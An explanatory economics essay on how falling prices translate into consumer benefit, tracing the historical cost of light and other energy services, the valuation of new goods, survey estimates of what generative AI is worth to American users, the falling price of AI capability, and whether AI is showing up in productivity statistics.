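BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes William Nordhaus's experiments with the oldest lighting technologies. He burned 9 kilograms of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the firelight with a light meter. Then he fitted a Roman lamp with a wick and filled it with sesame oil. About an eggcup of oil burned all day, with a brighter, steadier light than the wood. An open fire gives 0.00235 lumens (the standard unit of light output) per watt, according to Human Progress' *Lighting Costs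 Near Nothing Now*. Edison-era bulbs gave 2.6 in 1883, and compact fluorescent lamps gave 68 in 1992, about 29,000 times as much as the fire.

Nordhaus also expressed the price in hours of work, which avoids correcting for inflation over thousands of years. A candle gives off a thousand lumen-hours in about 77 hours, and a modern bulb does so in a little under one. Getting that much light took 58 hours of gathering wood in the Stone Age, 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. The time needed halved about every 22 years in the nineteenth century and every eight or nine years in the twentieth, so light got cheaper at an accelerating rate, as Kurzweil would expect. Most of the gain in efficiency came from switching to new technologies. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* shows that candles in Britain became only about three times as efficient between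 1700 and 1900. Britain's moves to gas and then electricity brought much larger gains.

The working time needed to buy a given amount of light fell 45,000-fold between 1800 and 1992, but partly because wages rose. According to official statistics, real wages rose 13-fold over that period, so the price of light relative to other goods fell about 3,500-fold, which is close to the British figure.

Ordinary price indexes missed nearly all of this. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimates that a traditional index overstates the growth in the price of light since the start of the nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. Bresnahan and Gordon, who edited the volume containing his study, put the gap at 3.6 percent a year, measured against an index of energy prices. Over 192 years that compounds to about 890-fold, near the lower end of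 his range. But Fouquet (2017), in *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, summarises the same research as an error of 25- to 750-fold, "depending on the method used". He doesn't say which methods produce those figures, and the highest is below Nordhaus's lowest, so the two ranges must come from different calculations. Nordhaus's range is the better one to quote because the yearly rate supports it.

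British data show how an error this large arises. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson 2005) puts the price of lighting fuel, adjusted for inflation, at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour in 1800 and 4 pence in 2000. Over the same period, the light from each kilowatt-hour rose from 36 lumen-hours to 25,000. A fuel price index includes the sixfold drop in the price of fuel but not the 700-fold improvement in lamps. The gap is smaller for heating. *Divergences in Long Run Trends in the Prices of Energy* (Fouquet 2011) compares an eighteenth-century fireplace, which turned about 10 percent of the coal's energy into useful heat, with one from the 1950s, which turned nearly 30 percent. Over that time, the price of coal fell by about 30 percent and the price of useful heat by more than 75 percent.

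### How the demand for light levelled off

The British records also include how much light people used, so we can tell which row of the earlier table lighting belongs in. Amounts below are in year-2000 pounds, and spending is price multiplied by quantity.

| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Use per person, in lumen-hours | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
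| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In the nineteenth century the price of light fell 32-fold, but people spent about seven times as much on it. In the twentieth century the price fell another 100-fold and spending halved, even though incomes rose fivefold. Fouquet and Pearson separated the effect of prices from that of incomes and found that the price elasticity was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and fell below 1 around 1900. Since then it has mostly been between 0.4 and 0.8. Lighting therefore moved from the row with exponential gains to the row where gains level off.

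Their explanation is that a little light only helps people finish their chores, whereas enough light lets them work, study and meet friends after dark. Once gas and kerosene made that affordable, the Victorians wanted much more of it. The effect of income followed a similar path. A 10 percent rise in income led people to use roughly 35 percent more light in the 1890s, but only about 3 percent more by 2000. By then the average person was using the equivalent of a 100-watt bulb for four hours a day.

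Using the formula with spending of £33 a year and an elasticity of 0.6, another halving of the price of light would be worth about £20 a year to the average person. Making light completely free would be worth about £81. These figures assume that incomes stay the same and nobody invents a new use for light, but they show that consumers gain little from further exponential price falls once their bill is small. The price may also have nearly stopped falling. Our World in Data gives £2.15 for 2023, in the same year-2000 pounds, although the newer figures may not be fully comparable.

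Not everyone agrees that demand has become saturated. Tsao and Waide combined data from six continents and three centuries, and proposed that both elasticities are close to 1 everywhere. If so, each halving of the price would still be worth about as much as the last. Fouquet and Pearson reply that elasticities of 1 would have produced a 60-fold rise in British use per person in the nineteenth century and a 500-fold rise in the twentieth, while the actual rises were about 220-fold and 50-fold. These figures are hard to reconcile with a constant elasticity for Britain. The errors partly cancel over the two centuries, which may be why a single number fits long-run data fairly well. Fouquet and Pearson's exact elasticities are much less certain. Their method gave implausible results for the effect of income around 1850 to 1870, which they left out, and they admit that the estimates could be artefacts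 of the method.

### Two centuries of heating, transport and lighting

A demand curve for 2010 has to include what people would pay for their first few minutes of light, but nobody in 2010 buys so little. Fouquet's solution was to use the past. In 1830 people did buy tiny amounts of light at very high prices, and those prices show roughly what a little more light was worth to them. He then adjusts each old price for the growth in income since:

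$$\text{value now} = \text{price then} \times \Big(1 + \sum_t \varepsilon_t\, g_t\Big).$$

Here $g_t$ is the growth in income per person in year $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is how strongly demand responded to income that year. Each year gives one point on the curve, from the small quantities of 1830 to the large ones of today. Fouquet joins the points and calculates the area under the curve and above the current price.

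Using this method, Fouquet found that the surplus from passenger transport rose from 4 percent of GDP in 1830, in the days of the stagecoach, to nearly 20 percent in 1900 and about 30 percent in the mid-twentieth century. It fell slightly from the 1960s. The surplus from lighting rose from 1 percent in 1800 to a peak of between 12 and 15 percent before or around 1950, and has since declined considerably. The surplus from heating stayed at about 6 to 8 percent for most of the period.

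He attributes the differences to how far each service changed people's lives. Railways let families move out of dirty, crowded cities and commute to work. Gas lighting let people do more in the evening. Gas heating mostly replaced coal fires, and buses mostly replaced trains. The people who switched to these were more comfortable or saved some money, but otherwise lived much as before.

The benefit from a technology can grow while its share of GDP falls, because GDP grows too. In 2010 the average person's annual surplus, in year-2000 pounds, was £1,300 from lighting, £1,500 from heating and £5,800 from transport. In 1950 the surplus from lighting was 13 percent of an average income of £5,400, or about £700. It therefore nearly doubled in 60 years, while its share of income shrank. This growth was about 1 percent a year, compared with roughly 2.5 percent a year between 1800 and 1950.

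Little of the increase since 1950 came from cheaper light. The price fell sevenfold between 1950 and 2000. With the elasticities for those years, this fall was worth £70 to £100 a year to the average person, depending on whether one uses the 1950 or 2000 demand curve. Most of the remaining £500 or so comes from Fouquet's adjustment for income, since richer people will pay more for the same light. So even the modest growth in this benefit came largely from general economic growth.

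The benefit of transport saturates within a single year's travel. More than £4,600 of the £5,800 surplus came from the first 1,200 of the year's 12,000 kilometres. A person who travelled 10 percent less would lose very little, although losing all transport would be a serious problem.

These estimates are difficult to check independently. Fouquet could compare his result with someone else's only for cars in 1923, where he got 1.6 percent of GDP and the other study got 1.8 percent. The method assumes that tastes stay the same, which Bresnahan and Gordon think is clearly wrong over such long periods. People in a modern suburb would be badly off without cars, but their great-grandparents could walk to the shops and chat with neighbours on the way. Part of what people would now pay for a car is the cost of living in places built around cars. Fouquet also warns that it might be too early to be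 sure that the peaks are really peaks.

The figures also leave out harm to other people. Fouquet cites an estimate that air pollution from these services cost Britain nearly 10 percent of GDP in the late nineteenth century, though the cost is much lower today. And an average doesn't show who gained most. *A historical perspective on energy innovation* (Fouquet, 2026) concludes that the rich benefited far more from these innovations than the less affluent did.

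### New goods

Price indexes work worst for products that have no close predecessor. The first antibiotic did something no earlier drug could do at any price. To include it in a cost-of-living index, economists need its "virtual price", the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. They then treat the launch as a price cut from the virtual price to the actual one. If the demand curve is a straight line and the virtual price is twice the actual price, buyers' surplus is half of what they spend.

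In *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, Hausman applied this method to Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. He estimated a virtual price of about twice the actual price. If other new brands are similar, the official price index for cereal may be about 25 percent too high, or 20 percent after allowing for limited competition between manufacturers. The method requires data on how sales respond to price, so for free products, including many AI tools, economists have to ask users how much they value the product.

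American statisticians don't estimate virtual prices. When Bresnahan and Gordon wrote, a new item took about five years on average to enter the Consumer Price Index, and its first recorded price served only as a baseline for measuring later changes. The index therefore missed both the gain from the item's introduction and the price changes of its early years, when prices usually fall fastest. Cars entered the index in 1935, although their quality-adjusted price had been falling by about 5 percent a year since 1906. Video recorders entered in 1987, about a decade after they began selling in large numbers.

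In the same volume, Shane Greenstein studied business computers from 1968 to 1981, treating a machine that could do a previously impossible job as a new good. Two small computers often can't do the work of one large one, so the price per calculation doesn't measure what the large one is worth. He found that these new capabilities provided up to half of computer buyers' surplus in the 1970s, in addition to the gains from better price-performance.

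Estimates of the gains from new products can also be too high. Bresnahan and Gordon imagine treating low hemlines as a new good because shoppers prefer them to high ones. When high hemlines came back a few years later, their return would count as a second gain, and the measured gains would keep adding up as fashion went back and forth. They also note that a new cereal must replace an old one, since people eat a limited amount of breakfast. A product that starts a new category, like the first painkiller or the first car, probably adds much more than the tenth variety within one.

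Nordhaus made a speculative estimate of how much this could matter for living standards. He sorted goods into three groups by how much technology had changed them, from food cooked at home to transport and medical care, and assumed a yearly error in the price index for each group. This gave him a lower and a higher estimate of the growth in American real wages from 1800 to 1992. Charles Hulten, who discussed the study, worked out what average disposable income in 1800 would have been under each estimate.

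| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 | Growth per year | Doubling time | Implied yearly income in 1800, in 1991 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official statistics | 13-fold | 1.3% | 52 years | $1,300 |
| Nordhaus, small error | 40-fold | 1.9% | 36 years | $430 |
| Nordhaus, large error | 190-fold | 2.8% | 25 years | $90 |

Bresnahan and Gordon say that these incomes "strain credulity", and $90 a year does if one imagines living on it at 1991 prices. The comparison is partly unfair, because people in 1800 didn't need to buy most of what was on sale in 1991. But the wage estimates have the same problem, because they value modern goods by modern tastes.

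Bresnahan and Gordon describe a choice between spending a thousand dollars from the Sears mail-order catalogue of 1893 and spending it from the 1993 one. By the official index, prices rose more than tenfold in that century, so the money should go more than ten times as far in 1893. But the old catalogue had no video recorders, and they guess that most people would put the true rise in the cost of living at three-, five- or sevenfold. If the official figure is tenfold, the index overstated inflation by about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year, similar to Nordhaus's adjustments of 0.6 and 1.4 points.

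Errors of this size could mean that living standards doubled every 25 years over two centuries, instead of every 52. But no estimate of the missing benefit from new goods brings the doubling time near the two years of Moore's law.

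## What generative AI is worth to its users

About three quarters of Americans who use generative AI (tools like ChatGPT that write text or make images on request) don't have a paid subscription. Sales figures and price indexes therefore show very little of what these people gain, so a group of economists asked them directly. They estimate that the consumer surplus from these tools in the United States rose from $116 billion a year in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. If that pace continued, the surplus would double every 18 months, as in the popular version of Moore's law. But growth slowed during the year, with more than four fifths of the increase coming in the first eight months. By most estimates, the price of a fixed level of AI ability fell much faster than the benefit grew.

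### How the surveys work

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to it. GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to count consumer surplus as well. For something people already have, the economists measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give it up, as in the phone camera experiment. Subscribers who give up a tool also save the fee, but according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, they take that saving into account, so the payment they ask for already equals their surplus.

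Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this method in online surveys of 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one amount chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

One answer reveals little about one person, but together the answers show how the share of people who accept rises with the offer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to these shares:

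$$\Pr(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the offer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept, which is $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \Pr(\text{refuse } p)\,dp.$$

This works because someone who wants at least $30 refuses every offer below $30 and so adds 30 to the total. The yearly surplus is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months.

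| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 | slightly lower |
| Users | 99 million | 115 million | more than 122 million |
| Surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion | $183 billion |

The July 2026 results come from a third survey of 2,000 people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the value per user fell slightly after March, so the number of users must have passed 122 million for the total value to reach $183 billion.

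Users seem to receive most of the value these tools create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025, about an eighth of the July 2025 surplus in the United States alone.

### Whether the surplus grew exponentially

The surplus grew by 48 percent in the first eight months and 6 percent in the next four. At those rates, it would double in about 14 months and nearly four years, respectively. If it had kept growing at its earlier percentage rate after March, it would have reached $210 billion by July. Even if it had only kept growing by the same dollar amount each month, it would have reached $200 billion.

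Up to March, higher value per user accounted for $31 billion of the increase and additional users for $19 billion, with another $5 billion from the two combined. After March, value per user fell, and all the growth came from additional users. The drop may be chance, because only about 270 people saw each offer in March, and with samples of that size the mean could easily be off by ten dollars. The earlier rise of $26.50 is harder to explain as chance.

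Some of the growth in users reflects the dates of the data. The user numbers come from a separate survey of adults aged 18 to 64 by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues. For July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the 48 percent adoption rate that Bick's group had measured in February. By August the rate was 55 percent. Using the August rate raises the July 2025 surplus to $133 billion and lowers its growth up to March 2026 from 48 to 29 percent. The March figure also uses an older adoption rate, from November, but adoption was growing more slowly by then. Starting from $133 billion, the surplus would take about 26 months to double at the past year's pace.

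The growth rate still varies when an earlier estimate is included. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for 2024. If that figure describes the end of the year, the published totals grew at about 36 percent a year until July 2025, 81 percent a year until March 2026, and 20 percent a year after that. This pattern could come from an S-curve or from a steady exponential with errors in the data, and four estimates are too few to tell which.

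However, the number of users can't keep growing exponentially for long. If all 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 used AI and valued it as much as users did in March, the surplus would be $308 billion, less than double the July 2026 figure. Any further growth would have to come from value per user, which the calculation caps at $500 a month. The calculated surplus for this age group therefore can't exceed about $1.2 trillion, fewer than three doublings above the latest estimate.

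### The typical user and the average user

In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, less than a tenth of the mean. Frequent use was the best predictor of a high value. The median was $36.90 higher for regular users than for infrequent users. Using AI at work added $9.10, and a college degree made no clear difference.

The median also grew much faster than the mean. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the July 2025 median as $3.39 in their table but as $2.27 in parts of the text. By the following March, it had risen more than threefold from the first figure or fivefold from the second. A smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024 found a median of 52 cents. If these figures are taken at face value, the value to the typical user doubled every three to five months, faster than Moore's law.

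The early medians don't give a reliable growth rate. Both figures for July 2025 lie between the two lowest offers, $1 and $10, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve between them. The 52 cents is below the lowest offer in the later surveys. A value that starts near zero can also multiply several times and still be small, and the rise up to March was only eight or nine dollars a month.

The mean depends heavily on the highest offer. The published mean and median for March imply that $\beta$ is about 0.41. On that curve, nearly half of the mean comes from refusals of amounts between $200 and $500, but the researchers tested no amounts between those two. Stopping at $200 would lower the mean to about $65 and the yearly surplus to $89 billion. Extending the same curve to $1,000 would raise them to about $200 and $280 billion. With $\beta$ below 1, the mean grows without limit as the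 highest offer rises.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider the $500 cap conservative because 12 percent of people refused even that much. But the share is about 17 percent on the fitted curve, so the curve may overstate how many users value AI very highly.

Nobody in the surveys had to give up AI, and people may answer differently when nothing is at stake. The researchers argue that this bias is probably similar in every survey, which makes the changes between surveys more reliable than the value found in any one of them. The question also covers only one month. Someone who could put off a few tasks for that long might want more than twelve times as much to go without AI for a year.

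A high value doesn't always mean people are better off than before AI existed. A freelancer whose competitors all use AI might want a large payment to work without it for a month, even if AI had left freelancers as a group no better off. Bresnahan and Gordon made a similar point about cars, which are worth a lot to people who live in places built around them. The surveys also leave out AI companies' profits and harms such as addiction and the loss of expertise.

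### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reports that this price falls by 47 percent each quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science required a new OpenAI reasoning model and cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold drop.

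The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when the first models reach it, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competitors catch up. The 13-fold yearly rate is an average over newer and older levels, so someone who needs only the science score above should expect smaller savings from now on.

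Other estimates, mostly for somewhat different periods, vary widely. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, group models into tiers by ability and follow the cheapest model in each tier. They find the price per token falls 97 percent a year, or 94 percent after allowing for models' increasingly long answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate a fall of about 70 percent a year.

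The slowest estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, and covers January 2025 to July 2026, nearly the same period as the surveys. Zhu combined thousands of list prices with a score for each model's ability, $\theta$, and fitted the equation

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\,\theta + \delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ measures how much more or less a model of the same ability costs in month $t$. By this method the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. It showed no clear change between January and July 2026.

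| What the estimate follows | Fall per year | Time to halve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price of the same model | 7% | 10 years | Zhu |
| List prices, adjusted for ability | 40% | 16 months | Zhu |
| Marketplace prices, adjusted for ability | about 70% | 7 months | Zhang and colleagues |
| Price of a given test performance | 80–90% | 4–5 months | *The Price of Progress* |
| Cheapest way to reach a test score | 92% | 3 months | Roodman and Bye |
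| Cheapest model in each ability tier | 94% | 3 months | Korinek and McKelvey |

The first row is so low because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and an index that tracks each model separately doesn't count the improvement.

The difference between Zhu's 40 percent and Epoch's 92 percent is harder to explain. Zhu averages over all the models on sale, including expensive ones, while Epoch looks for the cheapest. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data that met a minimum capability level got only 37 to 57 percent cheaper per token each year, depending on the level. Epoch measures the cost of answering a question, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens. Zhu found no clear fall in the cost per completed task, but had data on only 14 of the 87 models Epoch used for its price trend, too few to test Epoch's result.

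Zhu's estimate also depends on the scale used to measure models' ability. Six of the tests behind the scale showed signs that newer models may have seen the questions during training. Leaving those tests out hardly changes the ranking of the models, but the price trend also depends on the distances between their scores, and under one statistical method the estimated price decline shrinks from 59 to 32 percent a year.

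### Why cheaper AI has not brought equal gains

At Epoch's rate, the price of a fixed ability fell by a factor of 13 between July 2025 and July 2026, while the surplus rose by a factor of 1.6. The surplus therefore rose about 13 percent each time the price halved. At Zhu's rate, the price fell by a factor of 1.7, only slightly more than the surplus rose. The gap between the fall in price and the rise in surplus is very large on four of the five estimates that adjust for ability, but it isn't certain.

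One would expect a gap, given how people use these tools. Most users pay nothing, so lower costs benefit them only through better free models or higher usage limits. In the March survey, 83 percent used AI to look for information, such as facts, products or recipes. Someone looking for a recipe gains nothing when answering PhD-level physics questions gets cheaper. People who always choose the best model don't see falling prices either. *The Price of Progress* estimates that running the most advanced models costs 3 to 18 times more each year.

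There is some evidence of which uses still benefit from better models. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models and can easily switch between them. In programming, a leading model loses half its share of use within nine weeks as developers move to newer ones. In role-play this takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all, apparently because these buyers find last year's model good enough.

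The surveys also allow a rough test of Altman's claim that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential. If he is right, each additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities should raise value by a larger percentage than the last. The index has risen by about 14 points a year. Assuming it rose evenly, the surplus grew by about 4 percent per point between July 2025 and March 2026, and by about 1 percent per point after that. Value per user grew by 2 to 3 percent per point in the first period and then fell slightly.

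The consumer data don't support his view, but they are weak evidence against it, because many people don't use the models at the top of the index and may need time to find uses for those they have. The $500 cap would also hide gains among the users who value AI most.

### Business and research

Altman was writing about social and economic value in general, much of which these surveys don't measure. Nearly half of the people in the March survey use AI for their jobs, so the results include what workers gain from easier work, but not what their employers gain. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025.

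Use by software developers has grown far faster than the consumer surplus. According to Zhang and colleagues, traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, doubling about every ten weeks. Spending there grew about twelvefold in a typical year, even though prices adjusted for ability fell by 70 percent. Because spending rose while prices fell, as with lighting in the nineteenth century, the buyers' surplus may well be growing exponentially.

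OpenRouter's data probably overstates the trend, since the company's revenue grew faster than that of the largest AI developers. Token counts also don't measure benefit, because an AI agent can use a very large number of tokens on a program that nobody ends up using.

Data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, suggest that the rest of the economy is more restrained. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price firms paid peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and has since dropped to 68 cents. Demand for the best models hasn't surged despite the lower price. Fortune also cites Citadel Securities, a trading firm, which sees a split between a few technology-heavy companies that can afford the most advanced AI and other firms that use everyday models.

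Korinek and McKelvey try to measure the whole sector's output. They estimate that American spending on computing for AI grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. They divide spending on running models by their own price index, which falls 16-fold a year, and find that the output of AI models grew 39-fold a year. Zhu's price index would give only about fourfold growth. Either rate would be much faster than Moore's law, but both count output at a fixed level of test performance. Korinek and McKelvey warn that better test results may not bring equal economic value.

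The surveys leave out gains from faster scientific discovery. If researchers use AI to find a new drug, the patients who take it may benefit enormously without ever using a chatbot. Those gains could eventually exceed what users would accept to give up AI for a month, but they would show up in health data, probably only years later.

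## Progress measured in income, health and wellbeing

Income per person in the United States rose nearly 17-fold after inflation between 1870 and 2014, from around $3,000 a year to more than $50,000, according to the economist Charles Jones in *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016). Growth averaged about 2 percent a year and changed little, from 1.8 percent up to 1929 to 2.2 percent between 1929 and 2007. Income has therefore grown exponentially, but it takes about 35 years to double. It doubled about four times in those 144 years, compared with 72 times for something that doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

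Income per person here means GDP divided by population, an imperfect measure of benefit. As the American research organisation RAND notes, it leaves out most of the value of free digital services. It also excludes unpaid work and counts a thousand dollars the same whether a rich or a poor household receives it. Errors in price indexes may hide about one more percentage point of growth a year, but even at 3 percent growth, income would take 23 years to double.

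### What computers did for productivity

Most long-run growth in income comes from productivity, which economists usually measure as output per hour of work. In the 1970s and 1980s American firms bought computers in large numbers, yet productivity grew about half as fast as it had in the quarter-century after the Second World War. Economists call this the Solow paradox, after the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity ...". Imas now applies the line to AI in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

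Part of the explanation is arithmetic. To estimate what a type of equipment adds to growth, economists multiply the growth of its stock by the share of national income it earns. If the stock of computers grows by 20 percent a year but computers earn only 1 percent of income, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, found that productivity growth rose by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. They attributed about two thirds of the increase to making computers and using information technology. Syverson (2026) puts productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5 percent a year, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004. Transistor counts kept doubling throughout, even as productivity growth rose and then fell.

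Firms also needed time to reorganise. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, repeats the economist Paul David's comparison with electricity. Older factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but only if the owner redesigned the factory.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. While a firm retrains its staff and rebuilds its procedures, it pays for work that doesn't count as output, so its measured productivity falls before it rises. According to Imas, they estimate that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) is 15.9 percent above the official figure if you count the know-how that came with computers and software. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth.

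### Why fast sectors don't pull the whole economy along

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in Mozart's day. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. The same is true of much teaching and nursing. As the fast-improving sectors get cheaper, the slow ones can take up a growing share of people's spending.

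Suppose an economy produces only computing and care, using nothing but labour. Computing starts with 10 percent of spending. An hour's work produces twice as much computing every two years, but always the same amount of care. What happens to total income depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how readily people switch to whatever gets relatively cheaper. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, a fourfold fall in the price of computing only doubles the amount of computing people buy relative to care, so they spend half as much on it relative to care as before. With $A$ for the productivity of computing, which starts at 1, total real income is

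$$Y = \left[0.1\,A^{\sigma-1} + 0.9\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

or $A^{0.1}$ when $\sigma$ is 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Income after 10 years | Income after 20 years | Computing's share of spending after 20 years | Shape of income growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 0.3% | Levels off below 1.24 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% | Exponential, doubling every 20 years |
| 2 | 4.1 | 103 | 99% | Speeds up towards a doubling every 2 years |

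Computing becomes 1,024 times as productive in all three cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, that raises income by less than a quarter, because people soon have nearly all the computing they want and still need care. If people can't substitute computing for care at all, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and the gain can't exceed 11 percent. With an elasticity of 2, people keep replacing care with computing until the economy consists almost entirely of computing.

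Farming is a clear case of low elasticity. Farms employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employ less than 2 percent today. Farmers became enormously more productive, but people didn't want to eat that much more, so further progress in farming now adds very little to national income.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies the idea to AI. In its model, production consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and machines gradually take over more of them. Automating a task lowers its price and so its share of income, while newly automated tasks add to the machines' share. The two effects can cancel, so growth can stay steady even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

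### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, who calculated the price of light, asks in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* whether the real economy is heading for the kind of runaway growth in the last row of the table. He argues that the answer depends mainly on how well information can substitute for conventional inputs such as labour. In his simulation, as described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, labour is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Economic growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Capital earns a growing share of income, so its steady 10 percent improvement adds more to growth each year.

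The model gives six signs to look for, and Nordhaus found only two of them in the data.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Did Nordhaus find it? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Wage growth speeds up | No |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly |
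| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes |

He concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of his study, reports this conclusion as no singularity before 2100.

Some of these signs have changed since he wrote. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour has grown 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. This low share fits the model's prediction, but wages don't, since hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent after inflation over the past year. Productivity growth has recovered from a slow period but is still barely above its average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

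Such tests work best if a singularity approaches gradually. If machines suddenly became able to do most human work, earlier statistics might look ordinary.

### AI in the productivity figures

Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the surveys of what generative AI is worth to its users, thinks its effects now show in national productivity figures. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports his estimate that American productivity grew by around 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He believes firms are leaving the costly early part of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase". He admits that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. The Decoder notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

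According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon, the economist who co-edited the volume on new goods, that productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year so far, so he would win even if it dropped to about 0.8 percent for the remaining years. Winning wouldn't prove that AI was the cause. The Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that the pickup in growth mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far.

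Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is more cautious than Brynjolfsson. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) writes that signs of higher productivity from AI are visible "if you squint", but are "debatable and not large". Even so, Imas reported in March that Furman agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI was showing up in the aggregate numbers. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Furman estimated in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, which is less than a tenth of a point a year.

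The Decoder objects that the growth Brynjolfsson cites could come from building data centres instead of from using AI. Furman estimated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He found that the construction boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, since about three quarters of the additional investment went on imports. Adding the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent. That effect, built up over more than two years, is too small to explain why productivity grew 1.3 percentage points faster than usual in 2025 alone.

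A stronger objection is that productivity has grown faster recently because hours of work have grown more slowly. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that output has grown about as fast in recent years as in 2013–2019, while hours have grown 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. CSIS thinks firms kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021 and have since been correcting this. The industries that had kept the most extra workers did cut back the most, and none of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive. This is good evidence against a large effect of AI up to 2024, when the industry data end, but AI agents for programming only became common after that.

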